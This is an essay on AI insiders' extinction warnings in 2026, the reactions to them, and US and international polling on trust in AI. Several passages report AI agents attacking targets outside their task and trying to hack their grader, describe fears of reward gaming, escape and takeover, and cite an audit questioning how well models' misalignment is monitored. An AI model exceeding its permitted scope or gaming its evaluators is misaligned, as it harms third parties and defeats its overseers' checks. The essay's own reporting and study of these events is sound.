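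None of these studies varied the person delivering the warning. Researchers have compared a scientist with a journalist as the source of news about AI's environmental effects, but no published experiment appears to test former employees of AI companies as sources. Field came closest by randomly giving experts one of four texts, including one by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI. But the texts made different arguments, so any difference in response could be due to the arguments rather than the author. A proper test would give everyone the same warning and vary only whether it was attributed to a current executive, a former employee who kept their shares, a former employee who gave them up, or a professor with no ties to the industry. Participants would then judge separately whether the speaker was honest and whether the speaker was likely to be right.

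Research on climate change, another distrusted subject, suggests that insiders might be more persuasive if they relied less on their authority. Kim (2025), in *Persuasion in the Era of Distrust*, gave 1,435 people articles about the effects of climate change on Miami. Some articles explained how scientists had reached their conclusions, while others relied mainly on the scientists' authority. Readers accepted the message more often when the article explained the reasoning, apparently because they felt less pressure to agree, but their support for climate policies did not increase. Most insider warnings about AI have relied on the speaker's former job as the main evidence.

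## The resignations of autumn 2026 and the reaction to them

The insider warning with by far the largest audience also relied on its author's job. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic that day. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) that could improve itself.

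In seven posts, he said that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all" before the decade is out, and that executives admit this fear in private but sound calmer in the press. He predicted "superhuman systems that can hack anything" and acquire "real power and resources", according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2026). *I Agree With Jacob*, a blog post about the thread (paddo, 2026), says he also argued that no private company should start the last stage of the AI race by itself, and that preventing this might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

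According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon argued that the safety work at both companies was too weak to withstand the pressure on it, and that researchers who saw the danger carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped. He did not accuse either company of faking the work. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". His complaint was therefore harder to check than the one about OpenAI's exit agreements, which leaked documents confirmed.

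### Agreement from inside the companies

Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what people intend. He replied 83 minutes after Coxon's first post that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10 per cent within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

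Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Coxon, Hubinger and a colleague were warning of destruction "this decade", but Hubinger's estimate of 10 per cent covers the ten years to 2036. If the risk were spread evenly, it would be about 4 per cent by the end of 2030. The Center for AI Safety's September newsletter reported that Hubinger judged current models to be low-risk, so his figure is mostly about systems that nobody has built.

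Other current staff agreed with Coxon. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising very capable AI systems, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Joe Benton, another Anthropic researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected more posts, including one from Anna Wang of Anthropic, formerly of Google DeepMind, who called the fear "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the time "calls for extreme caution". His colleague Jason Wolfe did not know the odds of literal extinction but thought humanity would be "quite lucky" to find a path between the bad outcomes.

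These replies are strong evidence that some of Coxon's colleagues hold the belief he described, but weaker evidence of how common it is, because people chose whether to reply. Only an anonymous survey could test what Marks said about seniority. Hubinger's reply also fits poorly with the argument that warnings are marketing, since few companies would advertise that they have no plan for controlling a future product.

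Anthropic had made no corporate statement when The Next Web published its report. According to paddo, the company told CBS that it had some of the industry's strongest safeguards, and OpenAI declined to comment to three outlets. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive published a long essay, and the next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to help build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He presented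 this as a worry rather than a firm prediction, but readers will be able to judge by September 2027 whether agents have come close to doing it.

Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check safety promises and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
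3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", whereas Coxon had raised the possibility of a ban. In paddo's view, Amodei's agreement with Coxon "cost nothing and changed nothing". That judgment is too harsh if the evaluators can publish what they find, because outsiders have seldom been able to contradict a company's account of its own models.

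### Robinson, Bengio and Christiano

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. Robinson's job gave him a closer view of safety work than Coxon's had, but outsiders can test his judgment of the culture only against particular decisions.

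On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, who had backed Geoffrey Hinton's warning in 2023, published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, meaning those that build the most advanced models. His advice goes against a belief that Coxon said was common at Anthropic, that people there must build the technology themselves because nobody else will act responsibly.

Employees who stay lend their skill and reputation to a race they consider dangerous. Those who leave can speak freely, but they soon know little about the newest models, and their former employer has fewer staff who might object. Hubinger's statement was influential largely because he still worked at Anthropic.

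In November Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'*. Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to control it.

Christiano's deadline is closer than Hubinger's, but "high risk" is hard to score because it could mean a probability of 90 per cent or 20. If three years passed without the event he forecast, that would count heavily against the first figure and only slightly against the second. The cause he proposed is easier to study. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. OpenAI's agents did this when they tried to hack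 their grader, although the attempt does not show that such agents could take over anything.

### Coxon's rank, politics and money

Some people criticized Coxon personally. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduces a reply in which the political scientist Ian Bremmer expressed surprise that Coxon had reached so definite a conclusion "after six weeks on the job". Without his employment record, it is unclear how long Coxon had been at Anthropic. He told Axios four months, but Paddo also mentions a Daily Caller report that he joined in July, which would make it roughly six to ten weeks.

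The length of Coxon's stay at Anthropic matters less than Bremmer implied, because Coxon was writing about two companies. Marcus points out that Coxon had already spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI, and calls it absurd to describe him as an entry-level employee. It is fairer to call him junior, and his work on pretraining would have taught him more about how fast the models were improving than about the safeguards.

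Marcus found no real evidence behind a widely shared thread that called Coxon a Democratic operative. Sceptics also noticed that the Wall Street Journal had quoted Coxon in an exclusive 18 minutes before his first post, and that three accounts covering AI policy had shared the post within 15 minutes. He had evidently planned the announcement, as companies do, but that has no bearing on what his colleagues believe. According to paddo, nobody had yet answered some less well-supported claims about money from safety-advocacy fellowships.

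He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he forfeited them, but he still holds shares in OpenAI. A column in Fortune (2026) credited him with "putting his money where his mouth is". The OpenAI shares are unlikely to have motivated him, since he had just called the company irresponsible and suggested a ban that would probably lower their value. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1 per cent better chance of survival. This is weaker evidence of sincerity than forfeiting shares, because the trade is hypothetical. Zeteo asked whether Thomas and his colleagues would really do it when Anthropic sold shares to the public.

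Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, called the extinction claim "absolutely preposterous" and wrote that Coxon had been "huffing the fumes" at the AI companies. This charge of knowledge bias may be true of Coxon and everyone who backed him, but nobody can establish that without first showing that the forecast is wrong.

### Testimony, forecasts and expertise

Marcus defended Coxon against the personal attacks but rejected his conclusion. He valued the thread because it showed what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think, which Coxon was qualified to describe after three years at the two companies. He added that such thinking was presumably common but not universal. He told readers they did not need to worry about extinction by 2030. He thinks AI is already causing harm and that a constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" has made matters worse.

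Anthropic and OpenAI staff who replied largely confirmed what Coxon had said about their beliefs, but added almost nothing about how a future system would kill everyone. A reader can accept that staff hold these beliefs and still dispute whether they are right.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an October essay in Prospect magazine, Ball asked why people treat those who build AI as authorities on where it will lead. He was dismayed at how seldom journalists had examined where the claims came from. He wrote that they assumed the people making the technology must know best. The presenter of the BBC's *Newsnight* replied only "Wow. Oh my god." when Hinton said on the programme that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable".

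Ball blames a myth, which the technology industry has cultivated, that exceptionally clever men create machines nobody else can understand. The makers' supposed genius then becomes the reason to fear their machines. A second story, that technical progress is inevitable, discourages people from asking whether anyone should build the machines. Ball thinks the proper reply is to challenge this framing, and that arguing over whether the risk is 3 or 10 per cent already accepts too much of it.

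Ball is right about the interviews, and his point about inevitability applies to the companies' usual excuse that somebody worse would build the technology if they stopped. But the myth of genius is a poor description of Hubinger's post, in which he admitted that his team did not know how to control what the company hoped to build. He is an authority on his own work, even if he knows no more than Ball about how a catastrophe would unfold.

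Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, complained that the warnings were too vague to assess. He started from a formula that people use for floods and other disasters, R = H × E × V. Risk (R) is the probability of a hazard (H), times the value of what is exposed to it (E), times the vulnerability of what is exposed (V). For a flood, these might be the yearly chance of high water, the value of the houses near the river, and the share of that value the water would destroy.

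Benthall finds the exposure to AI risk clear enough, since it includes every human life. But the hazard is just "AI", a term that covers everything from spam filters to systems that don't yet exist. Marks had also written of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", and Benthall wondered what could be similarly bad. Researchers often use such phrases to mean a permanent loss of human control, but few readers of a short post would know that.

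### What the public was meant to do

The day after the thread appeared, a friend who covers arts and culture asked the technology reporter Emily Forlini what to do about the coming AI apocalypse. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, argued that Coxon had not told people what to do. He had shared no emails or screenshots, named no project to shut down and proposed no law. He mainly asked other researchers to call for different conditions before training a superintelligent system they did not understand. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear".

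The complaint about evidence is a fair criticism of his public posts, but he may not have had such evidence, since he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety under competitive pressure. Forlini overstates the complaint about remedies, because one of his posts did mention a temporary ban, though he did not say who should impose it, how long it should last or how anyone would enforce it in other countries.

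Politicians disagreed about how to respond. Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill to pause AI development, and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, found Coxon's words "scary as hell" but said a pause was impossible because China would not join it. He added that if there were going to be killer robots, he would "rather they be American".

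### Why this warning spread

Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September. Jan Leike's resignation post from OpenAI in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 about 1 million. News reports sometimes treated views as a count of people, but one person can account for several views. The gap is still very large, and Coxon held a less senior job than either man.

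Writers have proposed several causes for the reaction, but nobody has tested any of them. Paddo mostly credits current employees. When earlier researchers resigned, their colleagues mostly kept quiet, but this time Anthropic's own alignment lead agreed and gave a number. Forlini also cites the Hugging Face break-in, which gave people a concrete case of AI agents doing something that would be a crime if a person did it.

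Neither cause seems sufficient, because both were already present in July. The employees' letter calling for ways to slow AI development came out that month, after the break-in. Its signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, but it did not cause a comparable reaction. Perhaps one person's resignation interests people more than a petition does, or perhaps the phrase "kill us all" spreads more easily than "deliberately pacing".

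The expected share offerings may also explain the attention the warning received. Benthall noted that it came as AI companies were about to sell shares to the public. Investors and financial reporters were therefore watching closely, and a researcher who left just before his shares vested was bound to interest them. Still, the offerings may have affected how people interpreted the warning more than how many saw it.

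Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points to existing unease as an explanation for the reaction. In the United States, opposition to data centres first became a majority view in February and March 2026. By September, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 64 per cent of respondents did not think building them rapidly was a good thing, and 77 per cent worried about electricity prices. Amodei had already conceded in August that AI companies "haven't yet delivered on our big promises" (Semafor, *Amodei addresses AI backlash*, 2026). People who already resent an industry may be readier to share bad news about it, even if they are worried about electricity bills rather than extinction.

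Lichtenberg also describes a less flattering cause, the information cascade, in which people copy earlier believers instead of weighing the evidence themselves. For example, suppose people decide in turn whether to believe a warning that is as likely to be true as false. Each has a private hunch that is right two times in three and can see what earlier people decided. If the first two follow their hunches and believe the warning, the third should believe it even with a hunch against it, because two hunches outweigh one. Everyone later faces the same choice and believes it too.

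Millions of people would then believe the warning because of two people's hunches. The probability that both hunches favoured the warning would be 4/9 if it were true and 1/9 if it were false, so a fifth of such crowds would be wrong, whatever their size. Coxon's audience did not follow this pattern exactly, and colleagues such as Hubinger had their own knowledge. But the example supports Lichtenberg's point that a cascade can spread a true warning or a false one, so 169 million views don't make Coxon more credible than Sharma.

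### Suspicion of the calls to slow down

Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed Amodei's essay within hours, which made some people more suspicious. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he objected that Anthropic was winning the race it now wanted to slow, while preparing a share offering and telling investors about a possible $30 trillion market. Karpf saw no reason to let the industry police itself, even if Amodei's concern was genuine.

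The essay partly supports this suspicion. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and if every company slows equally, the leader keeps its lead. Altman and Musk would then seem to have agreed to stay behind, although their approving posts did not commit them to anything. The charge of self-policing is only partly right, since Amodei asked governments to impose the first step on other companies and said the second would need government support.

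Cal Newport was angrier about Hubinger's reply than about the resignation. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he treats the post as a threat. He also recalls hearing in 2023 of a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was only months away. It did not arrive on that schedule, and Amodei now dates the sharp acceleration to the summer of 2026.

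On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. American antitrust law forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, because customers then pay the same for something worse. Similar public statements do not by themselves prove an agreement, so the subscribers would need evidence that the companies had agreed to act together.

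The lawsuit fits poorly with the argument that the calls for a slowdown were marketing. If the calls were empty, the companies would keep improving their products at full speed and subscribers would lose nothing.

Amodei had anticipated the legal problem and had asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let competitors discuss safety. Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce consulted antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

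That month, Amodei (2026) turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists the five principles Amodei proposed: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Mowshowitz, who fears AI far more than Karpf appears to, complained that Amodei asserted, without arguing for it, that AI would go well if everybody did their jobs. A legal speed limit would at least avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with each other.

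## What happened to public trust, 2023 to 2026

Pollsters ask whether people trust AI companies, whether they trust what AI tells them, whether they think it is dangerous, and whether they use it. Headlines can call any of these "trust in AI", but the answers can change independently. Someone can use a chatbot every day and still check everything it writes, fear what later versions will do, and think its maker is irresponsible.

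### Trust in the companies

Gallup and Bentley University have asked Americans the same questions since 2023. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 40 per cent of adults thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, compared with 31 per cent in 2025 and 39 per cent in 2026. The share who trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly fell from 31 per cent in 2025 to 27 per cent in 2026, but was still higher than in 2023 or 2024. American adults as a whole became less negative for a while and then returned to roughly where they had started, rather than losing trust steadily.

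Young adults became much more negative. In 2023, 30 per cent of those aged 18 to 29 thought AI did more harm than good, ten points below the figure for all adults. By 2026 the share had risen to 47 per cent, eight points above the figure for all adults. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of this age group with at least some trust in businesses' use of AI fell from 30 to 20 per cent, and the share with none rose from 29 to 41 per cent. Worry about work may be part of the reason, since the proportion who expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs rose from 62 to 75 per cent over the same period.

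The Pew Research Center asked a different question and found a similar change. Lahiri's *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* reports that 52 per cent of Americans now feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 37 per cent in 2021. Among adults under 30, the share was 55 per cent, the first majority Pew had recorded in that group.

Gallup's question covers any business that uses AI, including banks and supermarkets. People trust the leaders of AI companies less. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in them, including 45 per cent who had none.

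A Generation Lab poll for CNBC asked 1,088 people about nine of these leaders by name, and a majority distrusted each of them. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was distrusted least, by 65 per cent, and Alex Karp of the data company Palantir most, by 81 per cent. *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image* (Tangermann, 2026) makes clear that the respondents were all aged 18 to 34, although Lahiri presents the results as the views of the public. The poll therefore mostly covered the generation whose opinion of AI had worsened most.

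About 75 per cent of the young people surveyed distrusted Dario Amodei, and about as many distrusted Sundar Pichai, who is much less known for warning of catastrophe. A comparison of two people cannot prove anything, but Amodei's warnings had not obviously made young people trust him more or less.

### Fear of AI and distrust of its makers

Quinnipiac also asked in September whether people were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Thirty-eight per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned. The total of 73 per cent was almost the same as the 74 per cent who distrusted the companies' leaders.

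Many Americans believed the warning while distrusting its source. Out of every 100 people, 73 were concerned and only 26 did not express distrust. Even if all 26 were concerned, the other 47 concerned people must have feared the danger while distrusting the people best known for describing it, so the overlap was at least 47 per cent of Americans.

A Politico poll asked more directly about belief. The London firm Public First questioned 2,064 American adults online between 13 and 15 September, days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. About half thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction genuinely believed it, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Only 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing, a view common among commentators.

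If the Politico and Quinnipiac polls describe the same population, together they imply that at least roughly a quarter of Americans think the leaders are sincere and still do not trust them. This position is reasonable, because a person can give a sincere warning without being trustworthy.

The Politico figures do not show where the public's fear of AI came from, because nobody asked. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, nevertheless concludes from them that the public is "buying what AI leaders are saying". Some people may have got their fear from the companies, and others from scientists, news of the summer's hacking incidents or films. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who took part in a later poll, mentioned *Terminator*. Distrust may even add to the fear, since a dangerous machine is more alarming when people one distrusts control it. When the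 Quinnipiac University Poll asked which worried people more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to do harm and 33 per cent chose AI agents acting by themselves.

The Politico question was about leaders who still run their companies, so it cannot show whether people find a warning more believable from someone who has resigned.

### Why the extinction polls disagree

At first glance, the 2026 polls seem to show fear spreading rapidly. Around the start of June, Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27 per cent of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* (2026) gives a total of 63 per cent of adults who saw at least a moderate risk in a Politico poll by mid-September. Quinnipiac's figure at the end of the month was 73 per cent.

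Two other polls from those weeks are often quoted alongside them. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) carried the results of a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre. The questions were all different:

| Poll | When and whom | Subject of the question | Result |
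|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument (Jain) | 29 May to 3 June, 3,008 registered voters | How likely AI is to cause human extinction | 27% said likely |
| Politico (The Express Tribune) | 13 to 15 September, 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that advanced AI destroys humanity | 63% said at least moderate |
| CBS News | Published 18 September, US public | Whether AI will act on its own to harm people | Most worried that it would |
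| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September, US adults | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| AP-NORC (Fortune) | Published 8 October, US adults | Speed of AI development | 64% said too fast |

Someone who believed all year that the chance of extinction was 10 per cent could have sounded calm in June and alarmed in September. In June they would have said that extinction was not likely, and in September they might well have called the risk moderate and said they were somewhat concerned about it.

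The totals also depend on which answers a reporter adds together. Politico's 63 per cent consists of 17 per cent who thought AI was "almost certain" to destroy humanity, 20 per cent who saw a significant risk and 26 per cent who saw a moderate one. Leaving out the moderate answers would reduce the figure to 37 per cent.

Answers about what should be done depend just as much on the options pollsters offer. When Politico asked whether AI development should pause or continue, 48 per cent chose a pause and 31 per cent chose to continue. Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options, and only 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. Many of those who chose a pause in Politico's poll would probably have chosen a slowdown if Politico had offered it.

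Comparing answers to a repeated question is safer. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll's March release, found that 55 per cent of 1,397 adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. The figure was 53 per cent in September. The March result has a margin of error of 3.3 points, so if the September sample was of similar size, the two results would have to differ by nearly five points (3.3 × √2) to be distinguishable from sampling error.

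The share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives had risen much more earlier, from 44 per cent in April 2025 to 55 per cent in March 2026. The share expecting more good than harm fell by four points over that year, and the share with no opinion fell by seven. Many Americans had therefore turned against AI well before OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems or Coxon resigned. But this question was about daily life, and the events of the summer and autumn could have raised the fear of extinction without changing the answers to it.

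YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI causing human extinction rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, going from 45 to 44 per cent. The three-year gap is too long to connect the rise to any one event, and by 2026 the United States had a Republican president who dismissed such warnings.

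Other polls differ on how far the parties have moved apart. In the Politico poll, 70 per cent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, as did 60 per cent of those who voted for Donald Trump. The gap was wider in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), where 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. But Eom, Mackey and colleagues asked 2,519 adults in October 2025 how risky AI would be for society and found almost no gap between the parties (*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). AI may have become a partisan subject within a year, or the question about society may have sounded less political.

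Fear of extinction has not made AI a leading political issue for most people. In June only 6 per cent of voters put it among their two most important issues. Jain reports that 25 per cent thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that highly. Only about 2 per cent thought extinction likely and ranked AI in their top two, so most voters who ranked it there must have had other reasons, such as jobs. The headline goes too far in saying that the rest "don't care". People may prioritise problems they think they can influence, and Theusch told the Associated Press that he didn't have "anything I can do to control it".

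### Use, and trust in the answers

More Americans used AI between April 2025 and March 2026, but their trust in its answers stayed low. The share who had used it to research something rose from 37 to 51 per cent, and the share who said they had never used AI tools fell from 33 to 27 per cent. In March 2026, only 21 per cent thought they could trust what AI told them most or almost all of the time, a share that the Quinnipiac University Poll describes as largely unchanged.

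AI use may have stopped rising in 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026) covers two surveys of about 1,300 adults, most of whom took part in both. The share who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16 per cent in February and March to 21 per cent in June and July, while the share who used it daily or almost daily fell from 22 to 16 per cent. With samples of this size, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about four points.

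The two sets of results can both be right. Quinnipiac asked whether people had ever used AI for certain tasks, and that number can hardly fall, because anyone who has tried it still counts after they stop. Annenberg asked about use in the past month. Some of the drop may be due to summer holidays, since almost-daily use fell most among adults under 30, from 25 to 14 per cent. But it also fell from 17 to 11 per cent among people over 65, few of whom are students.

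Low trust in AI's answers is partly good judgment. The most common reply to Quinnipiac's question was that people could trust AI "only some of the time", which is reasonable for software that mixes correct statements with confident-sounding errors. Eom and colleagues found that 74 per cent of adults knew that an AI system could be wrong even when it gave a definite answer, and 53 per cent said they had seen it give a wrong answer that sounded real. Nearly half agreed that generative AI could produce reliable content, but only a quarter thought it could tell true from false.

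Stronger evidence that AI is capable might not persuade people to rely on it alone. In March Quinnipiac asked people to imagine that an AI tool had been proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3 per cent wanted to depend entirely on the AI, while 81 per cent wanted both and 14 per cent wanted only the human. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, saw this as a sign of distrust. It could also be ordinary caution, because a human and an AI may catch different mistakes and a doctor can answer for a wrong diagnosis. Either way, results like those of Microsoft's diagnostic system are more likely to persuade patients to accept AI alongside doctors than in place of them.

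People who use AI the most tend to view it most favourably. In Annenberg's summer survey, 29 per cent of heavy users expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 54 per cent of those who had not used it in the past month. Using AI may improve people's opinion of it, or people who already like it may use it more. If use were the main cause, AI's reputation should have improved as it spread through 2025, but it worsened.

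### Other countries and the experts

American attitudes to AI are not typical of the world. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) collects the main international surveys, including an Ipsos poll of 23,216 adults in 30 countries in spring 2025. Fifty-nine per cent thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55 per cent a year earlier. Fifty-two per cent said the products made them nervous, also up slightly.

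Ipsos also asked whether people trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. The average was 54 per cent, with 81 per cent in Singapore, 39 in Britain and 31 in the United States, the lowest of all. Wording may explain some of the American result, because 44 per cent of Americans told Pew that spring that they trusted their government to regulate AI "effectively". But that 13-point difference is too small to explain the 50-point gap between the United States and Singapore.

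Countries where more people use AI also tend to trust it more. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries about AI at work. In India, China and Nigeria, more than 80 per cent used it regularly, and trust was similarly high. In most of North America and Europe, about half used it, and between 40 and 48 per cent trusted it. The online sample in Nigeria was more urban and educated than the country's population, which probably inflates its figures. These international surveys all date from 2025, before AI agents had broken out of their test environments.

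According to Lahiri, a survey for the European Commission found that 55 per cent of EU citizens expected AI to improve daily life over the next 20 years, and 84 per cent said it needed careful management. Two-thirds also thought it would destroy more jobs than it created.

AI experts are far more hopeful than the public. In 2024 Pew put the same questions to 5,410 American adults and 1,013 people who had written or presented work at AI conferences. The Stanford HAI report gives the share of each group that expected AI to have a positive effect over the next 20 years:

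| Subject | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 84% | 44% |
| How people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| The economy | 69% | 21% |
| Elections | 11% | 9% |

These experts had chosen to work on AI, so they may have been hopeful about it before they knew much. But they did not praise everything, as their view of elections shows. Expertise in AI is also of limited help in answering a question about the economy.

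Forecasts about the technology itself are a better test of expertise, and some can already be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and the public what AI would achieve by 2030. The experts predicted much higher scores on the FrontierMath benchmark and were closer to the truth, since the best model had almost completed its hardest tier by September 2026. But the public gave a higher probability that AI would solve one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. AI has since solved two of them, the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis. The public may have been lucky, or may not have known how hard the problems were, but the experts' knowledge made them too cautious on the question that turned out to matter most.

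Anthropic compared its staff's views on AI with the public's in August 2026 and published the results in October as *The AI expectations gap*. Of the employees who replied, 91 per cent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. On this evidence, the public seems to doubt the forecast rather than AI's present abilities.

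### Standards, audits and lawsuits

Most Americans distrust AI companies and want somebody else to check them. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 86 per cent would require AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9 per cent were opposed. In the summer, 68 per cent told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little to regulate AI.

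People agree less about who should do the checking. Only 36 per cent of the young adults in the Generation Lab poll thought an independent expert body should set the rules. Many people who want more regulation also have little faith in the politicians who would write it. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 per cent of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and few thought either party had an advantage on the subject.

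People with high regard for science are not much less worried about AI either. Eom and colleagues grouped people by how much they trusted science and thought scientists should help make public decisions. Among those with the highest regard for science, 37 per cent expected AI to be very or extremely beneficial to society, compared with 18 per cent of those with the lowest. The two groups differed much less on risk, with 48 per cent of the first and 53 per cent of the second considering AI very or extremely risky.

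The clearest recent change in opinion is growing opposition to data centres. Between Annenberg's two surveys in 2026, the share of people who opposed new ones in their own area rose from 49 to 61 per cent, and the rise was just as large among people who answered both surveys. The share who expected AI to harm the country barely moved. This supports Josh Marshall's view, in Talking Points Memo, that hostility to data centres is separate from fear of AI and not simply an expression of it.

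In October, the evaluation group METR published an outside review of part of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had said that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing the wrong goals was low. METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

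METR also saw examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these examples led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Readers of the public report could not have found this out themselves. But they now have to take METR's word about the unpublished examples, and critics such as Timnit Gebru do not consider METR independent. An audit reduces how much the public must take on trust but does not eliminate it. There is also no evidence that public distrust led to the review.

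Unlike METR, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, can issue subpoenas. In October it confirmed that it had sent them to Anthropic and OpenAI, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. The commission is using its power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices, so it can compare what the companies told customers with what their files contain. Its inquiry began in the summer, so the autumn's resignations are unlikely to have prompted it. It has not yet shown that either company deceived anyone.

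On 12 November the campaign group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, the nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' own statements that AI could threaten humanity.

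The court may still reject the case, since saying that a product might one day be dangerous does not show that selling it now is unfair. Four of the five companies also face the September lawsuit over their leaders' support for a slowdown.
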